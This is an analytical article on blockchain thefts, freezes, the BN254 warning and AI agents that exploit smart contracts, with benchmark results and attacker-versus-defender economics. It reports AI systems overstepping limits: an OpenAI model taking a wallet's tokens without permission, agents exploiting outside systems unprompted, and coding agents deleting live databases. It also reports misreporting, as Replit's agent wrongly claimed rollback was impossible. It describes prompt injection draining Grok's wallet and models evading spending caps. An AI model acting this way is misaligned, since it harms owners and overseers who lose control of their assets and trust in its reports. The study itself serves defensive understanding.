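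Sheikhalian wants networks to agree on emergency rules in advance, and wublock complains that the criteria are unclear. One useful rule would make a freeze expire after a week or two unless a vote extends it. Validators could still act quickly against a thief, but anyone who wanted to keep an account frozen for longer would have to persuade the voters.

### The DAO and later halts

Jakobson compares the Sui vote with the best-known reversal on a blockchain, Ethereum's in 2016. It followed a theft from The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract, with about $150 million from investors. Jakobson says Ethereum set out to recover that whole sum, but the thief had taken only about a third of the fund, some 3.6 million ether. The fund's rules kept the thief from withdrawing the ether for about a month, which gave people time to debate what to do.

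In July 2016, most of Ethereum's users and miners adopted new software that moved the ether to a contract from which investors could claim refunds. This change, known as a fork, didn't erase any earlier transactions and needed no signature from the thief. Some people refused to install the software and continued the old ledger as a separate network, Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed.

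The Sui vote caused no such split. In 2016, a miner who disagreed could continue the old chain without anyone's permission, whereas a Sui network needs validators with two thirds of the stake to sign its transactions. The 0.4% who voted against the recovery couldn't have run a network under the old rules by themselves. The possibility of a split limits the majority's power somewhat, because people who object to a reversal can leave and take part of the network's value with them, but Sui's dissenters could only sell their tokens.

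After thieves took about $128 million from the exchange Balancer in November 2025, two of the responses differed greatly in how many people they affected. Validators on Berachain, one of several networks where Balancer operated, halted the entire chain, so everyone using it had to wait. A bot operator who held about $12.8 million of the money there later returned it. StakeWise, which issues a token for staked ether, used its control over that token to take back about $19 million of the stolen money without interrupting anyone else's transactions. Kelp's pause on Yoink's address in 2026 was similarly narrow.

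Halting a network can stop only the stolen money that is still on it. In August 2026, Cronos halted after a theft of more than $75 million, but about $6 million had already left. That December, an attacker took about $2.23 million on a smaller network called Hydration. White reports that Hydration paused its network, but the attacker moved 361 ether and 1.35 million units of a dollar token to Ethereum. The table counts each unit of that token as $1 and places the transfers before the pause, which is an assumption.

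| Network | Taken | Left the network first | Share that left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cronos, August 2026 | More than $75 million | About $6 million | About 8% |
| Sui, May 2025 | About $223 million | About $61 million | 27% |
| Hydration, December 2026 | About $2.23 million | About $1.9 million | About 86% |

Three cases are too few to show a trend, and a large sum may take longer to move than a small one. But thieves who expect a freeze have good reason to move the money off the network quickly, just as thieves who expected copying bots learned to use private transactions. The Cetus thief still had nearly three quarters of the money on Sui after more than two hours, and a thief who has read about Cetus probably won't wait that long. Networks could delay large transfers across their bridges, but honest users would have to wait too.

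### "Assume it is cooked"

Tornado Cash breaks the visible link between a deposit and a withdrawal. A user deposits a fixed sum together with a coded version of a secret. Later, from a different address, the user submits a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that they know the secret behind one of the deposits without revealing which one. The contract checks the proof and pays out.

The proofs depend on BN254, an elliptic curve on which certain calculations are easy to do but, if the curve is sound, practically impossible to reverse. Someone who could reverse them might be able to forge a proof and withdraw money they had never deposited.

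On December 6, 2026, researchers at the Ethereum Foundation warned that BN254 "should now be treated as insecure". White notes that they meant insecure against ordinary attackers today, presumably those without a quantum computer. The researchers didn't explain the weakness or say what an attack would cost. Justin Drake wrote separately on Twitter that there was a "material chance" someone could drain Tornado Cash with one forged proof, for far less than the money it holds. He advised people to "assume it is cooked", meaning that well-resourced attackers could already do this.

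The privacy services Railgun and Privacy Pools also use the curve. Railgun held about $87 million and Privacy Pools about $9 million, so with Tornado Cash's $491 million, about $587 million was at risk. Tornado Cash's contracts can't be changed, so nobody can repair or pause them. The Foundation told users to withdraw over the coming weeks, adding "do not panic and do not rush".

The day before the warning, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name any algorithms. White's account of the BN254 warning doesn't mention a connection to the statement, and the timing alone isn't good evidence of one.

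### Why the warning may start a race

Withholding the details makes an attack harder, but attackers still learn from the warning that a weakness probably exists and that finding it could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. They also have a reason to hurry, because there will be less to steal each day as users withdraw.

Contracts that use zero-knowledge proofs offer a small precedent. zkSecurity, a firm that audits such systems, reports that a flaw in a project called Veil became public, and within days a member of its team realized that a contest run by another project, Foom, had the same flaw. About $500,000 was at stake, and the team member took the money to protect it. Another whitehat emptied Foom's contracts on Ethereum at almost the same time. Both were rescuers, but a thief could have acted on the same news. An attack on BN254 is probably much harder, since Drake expects it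 to take considerable resources, so this race may last weeks instead of days.

A simple model shows what matters most. Suppose users withdraw a fraction w of the remaining money each day, and an attacker able to take all of it has a chance a of arriving on any given day. For small values of both, the share of the money that users can expect to lose is about

a / (a + w)

If half of the remaining money leaves each week, w is about 0.1. If an attacker arrives after 30 days on average, users can expect to lose about 25%, or $124 million of Tornado Cash's $491 million. If the warning shortens that average to ten days, the expected loss doubles to about $247 million.

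The warning still wasn't a mistake, because without it hardly anybody would have had a reason to withdraw, so w would have been close to zero and an attacker could eventually have taken nearly everything. Since nobody can fix the contracts, keeping quiet would only have delayed the loss, unless nobody else ever found the weakness. A warning helps most when users can withdraw much faster than attackers can prepare.

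This makes "do not rush" slightly odd advice. Tornado Cash lends nothing and can pay everyone in full until somebody steals from it, so a depositor who leaves early doesn't harm the others. In a bank run, by contrast, people who hurry to withdraw can bring down a bank that would otherwise have survived, because the bank has lent out most of their money. Leaving Tornado Cash early may even help the other depositors, because each withdrawal leaves less to steal, and an attack stops being worthwhile once the remaining money is worth less than the attack costs. If a theft does happen, the people who waited bear the loss.

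The Foundation may have been worried about mistakes, since people in a hurry are more likely to use a fake website or send money to the wrong address. Impostors appeared quickly during both the Liquid negotiations and the jaredfromsubway.eth theft. If an attack might take weeks to prepare, it is well worth taking an hour to check the address. Waiting several weeks is harder to justify unless the researchers know that an attack is still some way off, and they haven't said that they do.

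Some deposits will stay whatever the Foundation advises, because their owners have died, lost their secrets or never heard the warning. Stealing money that nobody can claim leaves its owners no worse off. But that money adds to the total attackers could steal, so they still have a reason to attack while slower users are trying to withdraw.

A secret rescue like the one at Lien Finance would have been difficult even for someone able to forge proofs. Lien's rescuers could send all the ether to its developers, but a rescuer at Tornado Cash would be holding $491 million for people whose identities the service was built to hide. Depositors might have to reveal their secrets to the rescuer to get their money back, and so lose the privacy they had used the service for. Some of the claimants might also be thieves, such as the attacker who baited jaredfromsubway.eth.

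A freeze like Sui's wouldn't help much either, because it works only against a known thief. The contract accepts a good forged proof just as it accepts a real one, so validators couldn't tell which withdrawals to block. They would probably learn of a theft only when the money ran out and people with valid secrets couldn't withdraw. Ethereum could in principle repeat what it did for the DAO and adopt software that stops Tornado Cash from accepting these proofs. But honest users couldn't withdraw either, unless the change also gave them a safe way to claim their money.

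The Foundation said that Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets were unaffected. Halvorsen (2026, *Buterin*) reports, however, that by the next day Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin was saying that the cryptography validators use was "no longer comfortably safe", and that Ethereum's plans are shifting towards hash-based methods. Ethereum can make that change the way it reversed the DAO theft, by getting most participants to install new software. Tornado Cash's developers left nobody able to change its contracts. That protected users from anyone who might have seized their deposits, by choice or under orders, but it also means nobody can replace BN254.

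## AI agents that find and exploit flaws

Since 2025, agents based on large language models have been able to find flaws using only a contract's public code, before any thief or whitehat has exploited them. The bots that copied Trust's rescue at SushiSwap, and the imitation tools that researchers built to stop thefts, needed someone else to exploit a flaw first. The agents also cost so little to run that contracts too small to interest a human expert become worth checking.

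### Working attacks for $3.59 a run

*AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) describes an early test of AI agents as attackers. Its system, A1, lets a language model study a contract, write an attack, try it on a private copy of the blockchain and revise it, up to five times. An attack counts only if it ends in a profit, so a model can't pass by describing a flaw that doesn't exist.

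Gervais and Zhou ran six models twice on each of 36 past thefts, and at least one run succeeded on 26 of them. OpenAI's o3-pro succeeded most often, in 54% of its runs, at an average cost of $3.59. The three cheapest models succeeded in 15% to 18% of their runs, for ten cents or less. All 432 runs cost $335.

In simulation, the attacks took $9.33 million, but $8.59 million of that came from one project, Uranium, and the models may have memorized its flaw from their training data. When Gervais and Zhou deleted all the functions from eight of the contracts and asked the models to name each flaw, three models confidently named Uranium's, including the only two that had exploited it. For four of the eight contracts, no model could make a good guess. A1 also succeeded on five thefts that happened after o3's training data ended. Memorization could therefore explain most of the money taken, but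 it probably doesn't explain most of the successful attacks.

In their paper's summary, Gervais and Zhou overstate how much a late start hurts. They report that the chance of success drops from 86–89% for an immediate start to 6–21% after a week, but the two ranges measure different things. The first is the chance that a run finishes before the historical thief struck, while the second also accounts for the chance that the model finds a working attack. Measured the second way at both points, o3-pro's chance drops from 46.5% to 21%, which is still a loss of more than half. This estimate rests on only 19 thefts whose timing they could reconstruct.

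### Two flaws that nobody had reported

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published SCONE-bench, a larger test from a research fellowship project with Anthropic. It contains 405 contracts that thieves exploited between 2020 and 2025. Ten models, given up to eight tries per contract, exploited 207 of them for $550.1 million in simulated money. To limit the effect of memorization, the researchers looked separately at 34 contracts exploited after the models' training data ended. The three strongest models exploited 19 of those, worth up to $4.6 million.

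Xiao and colleagues concluded that AI agents could have carried out more than half of the blockchain exploits of 2025. This holds only for the kind of exploit they tested, which excludes thefts that rely on stolen keys or deception, such as the one at Bybit. They also estimated that the simulated revenue of the best models had doubled every 1.3 months, but two contracts accounted for 92% of that revenue, so the trend depends heavily on which models exploited those two.

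They then ran agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 against 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, so the agents couldn't rely on memory. All the contracts were for tokens on BNB Smart Chain with public code, recent trading and at least $1,000 available to trade. In this test, on October 3, 2025, both agents found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running the GPT-5 agent cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, which would have left a profit of $218.

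The larger flaw, worth about $2,500, was in a token that pays its holders a share of every trade. The researchers wrote to the developers, using contact details in the code, and got no answer. They then asked SEAL, the group behind the Safe Harbor agreement, for help. While they were still planning a rescue, an anonymous whitehat who was not working with them recovered the money and returned it to its owners.

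The other flaw was in a service for launching tokens, and the researchers found no way to contact its developer. Four days after the agent found the flaw, a thief used it to take about $1,000.

So other people got to both flaws at about the same time. A real attacker using the GPT-5 agent would have lost money on the scan as a whole if a rival had beaten it to either one. The simulation also had no copying bots. In the 2023 staged theft on the same network, such bots spent about 80% of the money on fees.

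The flaw worth $2,500 in October would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June, when the token had more money behind it. An agent that checked new contracts continuously would have had a better chance of finding it then. Successful attacks were also getting cheaper. Xiao and colleagues found that the amount of text a Claude model needed to produce one had dropped by 66% or 70% (they give both figures) in about six months.

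### An attacker needs one flaw, an auditor needs all of them

EVMbench, which OpenAI and Paradigm released in February 2026, scores three skills separately. An agent has to find the known flaws in a project's code, repair flaws without breaking anything else, or drain a flawed contract on a private test network. Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security* and The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reported the best scores at launch:

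| Task | Flaws | Best agent | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding | 120 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.6% |
| Repairing | 45 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 41.5% |
| Exploiting | 24 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 72.2% |

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) now gives slightly different figures: 117 flaws and a score of 71.0% on the exploiting tasks. GPT-5, about six months older, scored 33.3%. There are only 24 exploiting tasks, so each is worth about four points and small differences between agents mean little. OpenZeppelin (2026), a firm that audits smart contracts, also reviewed the flaws used in the benchmark and concluded that at least four of those labelled "high severity" can't be exploited in practice.

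OpenAI thinks agents do best at exploiting because the goal is clear and they can keep trying until the money is gone. When auditing, they sometimes stop after finding one flaw. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) quotes the original study's claim that "discovery, not repair or transaction construction, is the primary bottleneck".

An attacker can stop after finding one flaw, while an owner who wants a safe contract has to find them all. EVMbench has about three flaws per audit. If an agent had a 45.6% chance of finding each of three flaws, independently, it would find at least one 84% of the time and all three only 9% of the time.

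The scores also depend on more than the model. *Specialized AI detects 92% of real-world DeFi exploits* (Knight, 2026) reports a study by the security firm Cecuro in which a specialized agent flagged 92% of 90 exploited contracts, while an ordinary coding agent using the same model flagged 34%. Cecuro has an interest in that result, and a detection rate doesn't show how many safe contracts the agent would wrongly flag. But Cryptopolitan's *AI Agents vs Smart Contracts* reports a similar jump for attacks. In a test by the investment firm a16z crypto, an agent's success rate on 20 old thefts rose from 10% to 70% once it had organized notes on common kinds of attack. A benchmark run with a plain agent may therefore underestimate what attackers or defenders can do with the same model.

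None of this measures how well an agent would do in a race. EVMbench replays an agent's transactions one after another on a clean test network, so no competing transaction can get ahead of them. OpenAI says that attacks that depend on precise timing are outside the benchmark's scope.

### Newer models, and who gets them first

Those scores are already out of date. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reran SCONE-bench in May 2026 with 12 thefts reported since January. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12, for $35 million in simulated money. The next-best model tested took about $20 million. Makina was one of the contracts that only Mythos Preview could exploit. In the real theft, an address linked to a block builder overtook the thief.

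Twelve thefts is a small sample, and Anthropic was testing its own models, but outside evidence points the same way. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined several cybersecurity tests into one index and found that Mythos Preview was "a big jump" in the ability to exploit flaws. Epoch AI adds that earlier comparisons missed this partly because the older tests were so easy that they couldn't distinguish the top models.

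Anthropic didn't make Mythos Preview generally available at first. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) announced Project Glasswing, which uses the model to secure critical software. This head start helps defenders only while attackers have no comparable model. Cheng and colleagues expected similar models to be widely available within 6 to 12 months, between November 2026 and May 2027.

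*SoK* (2026), a survey from November, suggests that this was about right for finding flaws. It reports that agents can now find, confirm and repair flaws in real software without human help, and that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reached expert level at finding and confirming them within months of closed models. Only the models that companies restrict to selected partners had reached expert level at repair. Attackers don't need to repair anything, so the restriction may now be hindering owners more than thieves.

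The skill needed to use these models has fallen too. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, describes finding a serious flaw in a website plugin in six hours with two free AI models. Smart contracts should be at least as easy a target for a beginner with an agent, since their code is public and a test on a private copy of the chain immediately shows whether an attack made money.

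### Has an AI agent robbed a contract?

Nobody seems to have documented a theft or rescue in which an AI agent found a flaw in a live smart contract and moved the money by itself. The best evidence that agents can do something similar outside a test comes from OpenAI and involves targets other than smart contracts.

OpenAI reported in October 2026 that one of its internal research models had used a cryptocurrency wallet without permission that June. *AI has graduated from hacking companies to stealing from crypto wallets* (Schenck, 2026) reports that the model needed test tokens for an assignment and couldn't find any. After weighing the ethics, it got into a poorly protected wallet that had some, though nobody had asked it to take them. Test tokens normally have no market value, so the loss was probably trivial. *SoK* describes a more serious case from July, in which agents under evaluation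 at OpenAI turned to other organizations' systems without human direction and, over days to weeks, found and exploited previously unknown flaws. The AI company Hugging Face and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, both confirmed this.

The evidence that AI was used in actual thefts from smart contracts is much weaker. Stephen Ajayi of the security firm Hacken told DL News that attackers were probing thousands of contracts in minutes and making identical attempts on many at once. He called this "consistent with AI-driven automation", but an ordinary script could do the same. The article also names the $26 million theft from a project called Truebit as a likely but unconfirmed case. Cheng and colleagues' results are slight evidence against AI involvement in that theft. Of the models they tested, only Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 could exploit Truebit's contract, and neither had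 been released when the theft happened in January 2026. The thief could still have used another company's model, or guided a model by hand.

The OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026) links more than $600 million of losses to AI, including the theft from Kelp's bridge. But an AI system wrote that summary, and much of it describes attackers using AI to deceive people. Bitcoin News' *AI Smart Contract Exploits* cites a record count of about 70 DeFi thefts in the second quarter of 2026, with losses of $746 million. That increase would fit with AI making thefts easier, but the count doesn't show who found the flaws or how.

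In a clearer case of AI helping to create a flaw, a DeFi project lost $1.78 million in February 2026 because its code valued a token worth about $2,200 at $1.12. Live Bitcoin News' *Claude-Generated Code Linked to $1.78M DeFi Hack* reports that the auditor Pashov found Claude Opus 4.6 named as co-author in the project's records. The developers still chose to use the code, and comparing its price for the token with the market price would have exposed the mistake.

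### $6,000 for an attacker, $60,000 for a defender

Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, argues that the number of attacks an organization can produce will soon depend on how much computing it can buy instead of how many experts it employs. If so, the important question is whether scanning for flaws earns back its cost.

Gervais and Zhou work this out for two sides that use the same system. Each scan costs c, a share ρ of contracts has a flaw worth V, and each side gets there first half the time. The attacker takes all the money. The defender reports the flaw and earns a bounty, a share b of V. Their expected profits per scan are:

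Attacker: ρV/2 − c

Defender: ρbV/2 − c

Gervais and Zhou assume that a scan costs $3, that one scan in 1,000 finds a flaw, and that a defender receives 10% of the flaw's value. Finding a flaw therefore costs $3,000 on average. The other side gets to half of the flaws first, so each side spends $6,000 on scans for every flaw it wins. An attacker breaks even on a flaw worth $6,000, while a defender needs one worth $60,000.

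The gap widens as attackers and defenders spend their earnings on more scans. A $100,000 theft pays for about 33,000 scans, while a $10,000 bounty for the same flaw pays for about 3,300.

The tenfold gap comes entirely from the bounty, because the cost of a scan and the share of flawed contracts change both thresholds by the same factor. In the model, the attacker keeps everything they steal, but many of the thieves in earlier cases didn't. If the attacker keeps only a share k, the gap is k/b instead of 1/b. The table applies the formulas to a few changes, one at a time.

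| Assumption changed | Attacker breaks even at | Defender breaks even at |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $6,000 | $60,000 |
| A scan costs $0.30 | $600 | $6,000 |
| One contract in 100,000 is flawed | $600,000 | $6 million |
| The bounty is 50% | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| The attacker keeps 15%, as at sBOLD | $40,000 | $60,000 |

Cheaper models lower the range of flaw values at which only thieves can profit from scanning, but they don't eliminate it. At $3 a scan, looking for a $20,000 flaw is profitable only for someone who intends to steal the money. At $0.30, an honest researcher can profit too, and only flaws worth between $600 and $6,000 are profitable for thieves alone.

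According to *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025), obscure systems were always badly protected, but an expert's time cost more than most of them were worth, so attackers concentrated on flaws that affected many victims at once. When an agent can study each small target for a few dollars, that expense no longer deters attackers.

A larger bounty narrows the gap, but the owner pays for it. Gervais and Zhou say that closing the gap would require bounties close to the full value of the exploit, or defensive costs about ten times lower. An owner who pays a 100% bounty loses as much as in a theft. A cap on the bounty widens the gap for the largest contracts, because the attacker's reward has no cap.

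The model leaves out the risk of prison and the cost of laundering, which makes attacking look more profitable than it is. It also understates the cost of defending, because it omits the staff who check and report findings. Finally, it assumes that every scan of a flawed contract finds the flaw, although o3-pro succeeded only about half the time. Correcting for that raises the thresholds to about $11,000 and $111,000, but the gap is still tenfold.

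### Testing before launch

The defender in this model is a bounty hunter, who receives a tenth of the money saved. An owner who tests a contract before launch is in a much better position, because nobody else can take the money yet and the owner keeps all of it if a theft is prevented. With Gervais and Zhou's figures, the owner breaks even at c/ρ, or $3,000, which is half the attacker's threshold. This assumes that the scan works and that a thief would otherwise have taken everything.

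So the two views of who gains partly concern different defenders. Gervais and Zhou's worry applies to outsiders who protect strangers' contracts for a reward. Xiao and colleagues urge developers to adopt AI for defense, and are thinking mainly of owners checking their own code. They published SCONE-bench partly for this purpose, arguing that attackers already had enough reason to build such tools. In *Introducing EVMbench*, Paradigm offers an auditing agent built from the benchmark, and OpenAI has promised $10 million in credits for cyber defense. At $3 a scan, that would pay for more than three million scans, although OpenAI intends the credits mainly for open-source software and critical infrastructure.

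Testing first also weakens the argument that an attacker needs only one flaw. The 84% chance of finding at least one of three flaws assumed that nobody had tested the contract. If the owner has already run the attacker's own agent and repaired everything it found, a second run will probably find little, even if the contract still has flaws. The owner needs to find only the flaws that attackers can find.

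That works until attackers get a better agent. Suppose GPT-5.3-Codex can exploit every flaw that GPT-5 can, and an owner has already used GPT-5 to find and repair those flaws. Going by EVMbench's scores, an attacker using the newer model about six months later could still exploit about 38 of every 100 original flaws. An owner therefore has to repeat the test whenever a better model appears, preferably before attackers can use it. A scan costs a few dollars, which is trivial for a contract holding millions, but somebody must still be maintaining the contract and able to change it.

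Small and abandoned contracts are harder to protect. Xiao and colleagues found two flawed contracts whose developers either didn't answer or couldn't be reached. Testing before launch can't help a contract that is already running. Somebody else could scan such contracts as a public service, but this is hard to justify on financial grounds alone. In October 2025, finding flaws that put $3,694 at risk would have cost $3,476, and somebody would still have had to carry out the rescues.

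Nobody can change some contracts, such as Tornado Cash's, so if a scan finds a flaw in one, defenders can only warn depositors to withdraw their money. Attackers can search the same code again with every new model for as long as the contract holds money.

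## What the blockchain evidence says about deploying AI agents

People now give AI agents money to spend, sometimes on the same public blockchains where bots bid for 0xSifu's ether. The races there raise the worry that competition will push owners to let agents act without asking, and that some of the agents' mistakes will then be permanent. But few settings outside DeFi meet all the conditions this argument depends on, and the best-documented mistakes of AI agents so far were unrelated to racing.

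### Wallets, cards and limits in late 2026

In November 2026, the network Base added wallets that let AI agents receive, transfer and spend money (EconoTimes, *AI Agents Gain Wallet Access on Base*). The same week, the exchange Coinbase gave customers more control over how their agents trade (PYMNTS, *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades*, 2026).

Shops and banks have been more cautious. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* that Walmart planned to let customers set a spending limit for an agent and approve its purchases before they go through. JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab were blocking transfers of customers' money by outside agents that the banks hadn't authorized.

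A spending limit does not restrict what an agent may buy. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) notes that an agent can stay below the limit on a company card and still exceed its authority. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the customer authorized, and that in November the industry was still discussing who should pay when the two differ.

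A limit also fails if the agent can raise it. In tests by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale, nine out of ten frontier models got around a user's spending cap when they had access to the user's email, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026).

### Lobstar Wilde's $441,000 gift

In February 2026, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet with $50,000 in it and an account on X. He told it to make no mistakes, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*. Strangers soon created a token named after the agent and gave the agent 5% of the supply. The agent regularly sent a few hundred dollars' worth of the token to people who asked for money, and within days it sent one of them everything it had.

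*My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, a post by Pash (pashpashpash), explains the error. The agent's session had crashed because a tool name exceeded a 200-character limit. Pash started a new session and had the agent read its old conversations. From these it resumed its habit of giving tokens away, but it did not learn that it already held about 52 million of them. When a user asked for about $320, the agent bought roughly that much of the token, checked its balance only afterwards, and treated the whole balance as the new purchase, without anyone having hacked it or tricked it into sending more.

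*AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (Sikder, 2026) gives a lower value of about $250,000 and reports that the bot sent 1,000 times the intended number of tokens. Pash's explanation fits better than a misplaced decimal point, because with a decimal error the amount sent would have matched the agent's entire balance only by coincidence.

The loss was also smaller than the headline figures. SolanaFloor values the tokens at $441,000, but the recipient sold them within about 15 minutes for only around $40,000, probably because there weren't enough buyers. The publicity also increased trading in the token, which earned the agent fees. By the end of the weekend, its wallet held more than $300,000.

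Pash had put in $50,000 and may have thought that was the most he could lose. Strangers then increased the amount at risk about ninefold without asking him. A wallet-enforced limit of $1,000 per transfer would have prevented the mistake while still allowing all the gifts and payments that Pash describes.

### Errors without a rival

Replit's coding agent deleted a live company database in July 2025, although the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin had told it to make no changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin asked about restoring it, the agent wrongly said a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data himself. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data.

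There are several similar reports:

- In April 2026, the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds, according to Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*.
- In July, Antipov reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data.
- In October, an agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a Swedish television season weeks before its release, and the backup had failed too. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* adds that the broadcaster blamed "the human factor" instead of AI.
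- Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*.

As far as the reports show, neither these agents nor Lobstar Wilde had a rival. They did their damage too fast for anyone to step in, but their owners would have lost almost nothing by making them wait for approval. So the races in DeFi don't explain these errors. Owners either skipped approval for convenience or asked for it in an instruction that the agent could ignore.

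One case looks like the traps set for trading bots. In May 2026, an attacker tricked two AI systems, Grok and Bankrbot, into sending away tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000, according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that nobody at xAI, which makes Grok, administered the wallet. Bankr, the wallet service, says about 80% of the money came back.

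### Does the argument carry over?

The first step in the argument from DeFi is that when rivals act in milliseconds, an owner whose agent waits for approval will lose, so owners stop requiring approval. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe the same pressure in financial markets, where competition forces firms to use programs that act much faster than the people overseeing them. A company with an intruder in its network faces similar pressure. Ordinary shopping could become a race too. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, think that people's assistants may come to negotiate with one another at ever higher speeds. The pressure does not apply to tasks without rivals, such as tidying a database.

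The next condition is that acting reveals something a rival can use, as Trust's rescue revealed the flaw at SushiSwap. A software update can also reveal a flaw, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions to find what the developers fixed. Large share orders reveal a trader's intentions. An agent that pays an invoice reveals almost nothing useful to a rival.

The argument also assumes that a protective agent needs the same powers as a harmful one. At Lien Finance it did, but only because the contract apparently offered no other way to protect the money. A bank's fraud software can hold a suspicious payment without being able to send the money anywhere else, and the pause function in a smart contract is similar. Whether the assumption holds therefore depends largely on what the designers built. Network security is in between, since an agent that removes an intruder may need permission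 to delete files and close accounts, and could do great harm with it.

The last condition is that errors are permanent. The recent cases don't divide neatly between blockchains and everything else:

| Incident | Where it happened | What the owner recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replit, July 2025 | Company database | Apparently all the data |
| Lobstar Wilde, February 2026 | Blockchain | None of the tokens, as far as anyone has reported |
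| Grok's wallet, May 2026 | Blockchain | About 80%, by Bankr's account |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Database | Part of the data |
| Swedish television season, October 2026 | Production server | Only the raw footage, which the agent hadn't deleted |

In these five cases, whether an error could be undone depended on the owner's preparation and other people's goodwill, as well as on the technology. Most of the money from Grok's wallet came back because somebody returned it, while the television edit was lost because a backup had failed. Five cases is a small sample, and the press tends to pick dramatic ones.

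Putting the conditions together gives a rough picture of where the evidence from DeFi applies:

| Setting | Fast rivals | Acting reveals something useful | Protector needs harmful powers | Errors are permanent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rescue from a flawed contract | Yes | Yes, unless it is private and complete | Yes, if there is no pause | Usually |
| Removing an intruder from a network | Often | Yes, to the intruder | Partly | Depends on backups |
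| Automated share trading | Yes | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Coding agent on a live database | No | No | No | Depends on backups |
| Shopping with a card | Seldom | Little | No | Seldom |

Network defense is most similar to the DeFi cases. The last two rows describe what most people use agents for, and the argument fails at its first step for those uses.

### Courts, insurers and cancelled trades

A critic could go further and say that DeFi is a strange place to look for lessons about AI agents. Anyone can see the code and the money, a successful thief gets the money within seconds, and the victim often can't identify anyone to sue. By contrast, when an agent uses a company card, banks can refuse a payment, customers can dispute one, and insurers may cover the loss.

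The "flash crash" of May 6, 2010 supports both sides. Hammond and colleagues report that the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, while trading volume rose to almost eight times that of the day before. Tomašev and colleagues say that trading algorithms are thought to have triggered the crash, but Hammond and colleagues note that later studies found the algorithms contributed to it without causing it. Either way, the crash happened on regulated exchanges, among identifiable firms that could be sued. Those safeguards evidently hadn't removed the pressure to act faster than people can follow.

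But they did help afterwards. According to the US regulators' joint report on the crash, prices recovered after a five-second halt in one futures market, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at extreme prices. Nobody could undo 0xSifu's loss in this way. So the crash is evidence for the argument's claim about speed but against its claim about permanence.

Hammond and colleagues give a reason permanence might spread anyway. A promise or threat is most convincing when the person who made it can't back out, so people have an incentive to hand the decision to an agent that no human can override. Tornado Cash's unchangeable contracts are a commitment of this kind.

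Agents may also move to places where payments are final. Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, expect a large economy of AI agents to develop by accident, closely connected to the human one, and they discuss blockchains as part of its foundations. The wallets on Base are a small step toward such an economy. Tomašev and colleagues also want unchangeable ledgers so that investigators can trust the record of what agents did. Payments could still be reversible, since a bank can permanently record both a transfer and its later reversal. A public blockchain normally makes the transfer permanent as well as the record.

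Insurance and refunds depend on establishing what went wrong, which may be hard if a bank can't see what the customer authorized. Tomašev and colleagues list seven possible causes of harm by an agent, including a faulty model, a malicious request and an attack by another agent, and who is liable could depend on the cause. They suggest that the law treat a coordinated group of agents as a single accountable entity, much as it treats a company. A victim could then sue the group, but would recover money only if someone had provided it with funds.

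Both works are mostly about future systems, and neither measures how often current agents cause lasting harm. The critic seems right about most agents in use today. The DeFi record is more relevant to the minority of agents that face fast opponents, and to anyone deciding whether to let an agent make payments that can't be reversed.

### What each response costs

| Response | Best evidence | Main cost |
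| --- | --- | --- |
| Faster automated defense | BACKRUNNER saved $11.2 million in 28 incidents | Bidding fees, false alarms, and software with the power to take money |
| Delays, spending caps and human approval | Simple limits on losses, which would have stopped Lobstar Wilde's gift | Slower service and missed rescues |
| Removing the race | Theory and measurements from share trading | New infrastructure, and in some designs trusted key holders |
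| Powers to reverse | Sui froze $162 million of a $223 million theft, and Lemkin recovered his data | Someone can misuse the power |

Faster defense has the best record against actual thefts, but much of the evidence comes from the team that built the system. Faster defense also adds another fast agent to the race. At AnySwap, rescuers raised the price by bidding against one another. Hammond and colleagues expect more instability as fast agents multiply, especially if many of them run on the same few models and react to the same signal at once.

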